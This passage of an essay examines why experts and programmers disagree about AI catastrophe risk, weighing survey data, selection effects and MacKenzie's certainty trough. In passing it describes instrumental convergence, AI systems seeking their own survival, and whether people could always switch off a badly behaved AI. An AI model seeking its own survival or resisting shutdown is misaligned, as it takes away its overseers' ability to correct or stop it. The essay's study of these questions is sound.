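Years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence of safety. Suppose the true risk is 5% over a century, spread evenly, or about 0.05% a year. The probability of ten safe years would then be 99.5%, compared with 100% if there were no risk, so ten safe years can hardly help anyone decide between the two views. If the danger begins only when somebody builds a much more capable system, the years before that are even less informative.

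### What experience can still add

All of this applies to intuitions. A person without a trustworthy intuition can still make an argument whose steps other people can check. Some of those steps may involve questions on which one profession gets good feedback.

An argument that people will lose control of AI might include the claim that companies ignore warnings when they are in a hurry, which veteran programmers know a lot about. It might also include the claim that training can hide a fault without removing it, which researchers have tested. But nobody has practice at judging whether all the steps together lead to extinction.

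Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, use the term "experience-based experts" for people whose specialist skill comes from experience and not from a formal qualification. A programmer who has maintained hospital software for decades is such an expert on how hospitals cope when the software fails, whether or not she has studied machine learning, but that experience doesn't make her an expert on superintelligence. They also point out that governments often have to act before scientists agree.

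Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, see the disagreement as a sign of an immature field. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the book's companion website, they contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, where they think practically every scientist would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. Their view has some support, since researchers do understand their models poorly. But physicists could explode a bomb in the desert and measure the result. Experts in a mature field might also disagree about a question on which they get no feedback, and immaturity alone doesn't show which side is right. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the disagreement doesn't prove their case, and they sensibly advise readers to judge the arguments themselves.

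### Are programmers in the "certainty trough"?

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the people most confident in a technology are those one step away from it, who rely on it without making it. The builders have more doubts because they know where they guessed and which tests they skipped. People further away, including supporters of a rival technology, also have more doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the line starts high, dips and rises again, and the dip is the trough.

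Donald MacKenzie developed the idea while studying nuclear missiles. Guidance engineers knew how much their accuracy figures depended on assumptions, because nobody could test a missile on its wartime route. Military planners tended to accept the figures, and supporters of bomber aircraft attacked them.

Programmers who use AI but don't train models seem to be one step away from the work of making it. If they are in the certainty trough, where people who use a technology are less uncertain about it than the people who build it, that could explain why some of them are calm while the people who make the models worry.

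A serious problem with this explanation is that MacKenzie's trough describes certainty that a technology works, while the calm programmers are certain that people will stay in control. Programmers have been using AI more while trusting its output less, and someone can doubt that an agent will finish a job without doubting that she can switch it off. The trough also doesn't account for the most worried researchers, who are certain of disaster. If builders are less sure than users, they should give wide ranges, such as "somewhere between 1% and 40%".

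Distance is also hard to measure in AI, because almost everyone who makes one part uses other people's parts. A medical-imaging researcher uses a chatbot much as a programmer does. A programmer who builds coding agents writes the scaffold but uses somebody else's model.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie's idea and say their survey supports the view that "distance lends enchantment", with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI. Their published results give little support for this. They asked how far each person's job involved AI, and 75% said "mostly", 20% "somewhat" and 4.7% "slightly", while 32 people said "not at all". But they compared groups' worries by gender, employer, optimism, views of the public and belief that AGI is inevitable, not by closeness to AI.

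It would have been difficult to do with the rarer worries, because the last two groups contain about 230 people, and only about eight of them would name existential risk at the survey's overall rate of 3.4%. One result points the other way. 25% of the British public answered "don't know" when asked whether companies should be free to train models on public text and images, compared with 5% of researchers, although being unsure about copyright is different from doubting a technology.

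Neither the survey of people who train models nor the surveys of programmers compare the two groups, so existing data can't show whether programmers are in MacKenzie's certainty trough. A proper test would compare people who train models, programmers who use them and programmers who avoid them. Each person would estimate how reliable AI is and how likely people are to keep control of a much more capable system, giving a range for each estimate. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, the programmers who use AI will give the narrowest ranges.

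### Why do people who know the safety literature worry more?

Field asked AI experts how well they knew several ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to say people overstate catastrophic risks. Another was scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

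Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang term for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, cites Field as showing that experts' disagreement "follows partly from" their different exposure to safety ideas. His survey doesn't show this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worried people may also read more about the risks because they are worried.

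The safety researchers in the sample could explain much of the correlation. They know the terms from work, and they worry far more than the others. They made up about 9% of respondents, and their average answer on overstated risks was about 1.45 standard deviations below everyone else's. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is a guess. Even if knowledge made no difference within either group, the correlation for the whole sample would be

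0.09 × 0.91 × 1.5 × (−1.45) ≈ −0.18

That is most of the −0.23. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether anything is left.

A person's other beliefs may also lead them both to read about AI's dangers and to worry about them. Someone who expects AGI, for example, has an obvious reason to do both. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable. About 5% of these believers named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of non-believers, who were much more likely to name hype. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found that believers were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

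Field ran an experiment, which is the best way to separate these explanations. He randomly gave each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change could easily have been due to chance, and the four readings had similar effects.

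This suggests that five minutes of reading doesn't change many minds, but it provides little evidence about the effect of years of study. The experiment was also small. If the 87 people who continued past the reading were split evenly, each group had about 22, and comparing two groups' final answers would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale.

A university with more applicants than places on its AI safety course could better test whether the course makes students more worried or worried students choose the course. It could choose students by lottery and question all the applicants before the course, after it and a year later. If those who got places became more worried than those who didn't, the course was the cause. If applicants were already more worried than other students before the course, worry had led people to apply. Both could be true,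 and the results would show how large each effect was.

The course should also teach the best objections. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, and a term of lessons might convert a few more, but that wouldn't make astrology true. If students became worried after reading the warnings and calmed down after reading the objections, they might just be agreeing with whatever they read last.

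Field also found that the most worried people knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods. Sceptics could misuse this finding to claim that these people worry because they don't understand the engineering. That claim would need the same kind of test, because people who worry about future systems may just spend less time on today's methods.

### Who leaves and who never joins

Worried people also leave fields, which can make a profession look calmer than it otherwise would. If 200 of 1,000 machine-learning researchers find the danger convincing and half of those 200 leave, 100 of the remaining 900 are worried. The share falls from 20% to 11% without anyone changing their mind. If those who leave become safety researchers, they also add to the number of worried people in that group, so a survey will find a wider gap between the two groups.

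Geoffrey Hinton left Google and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, but famous resignations don't show how often worry about AI drives people away. Nobody seems to have counted the people who left quietly, or the students who found the danger convincing and chose another subject. Worry also draws some people into the field, as it did many of Anthropic's early employees. Without knowing how many people left or stayed away because of worry and how many joined because of it, it is impossible to say whether surveys of researchers overstate or understate how convincing the danger looks to people who understand the field.

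Surveys of current researchers miss people who have left the field, however many respond. Someone could trace everyone who published at a leading machine-learning conference in 2015, including those who have since left, and ask what they do now and why. Some would misremember their reasons, so it would be better to follow newcomers from the start.

A long career is also weaker evidence for a veteran's view of AI when that view influenced the choice of career. A programmer who became convinced in 2015 that AI would transform the world, for better or worse, had a good reason to retrain in machine learning. Many who still write banking software weren't convinced. Some of them may think twenty years of programming taught them to doubt AI, when they stayed in programming partly because they already doubted it. Similarly, someone who has spent twenty years on neural networks probably expected a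 lot from them at the start, when most of the field did not.
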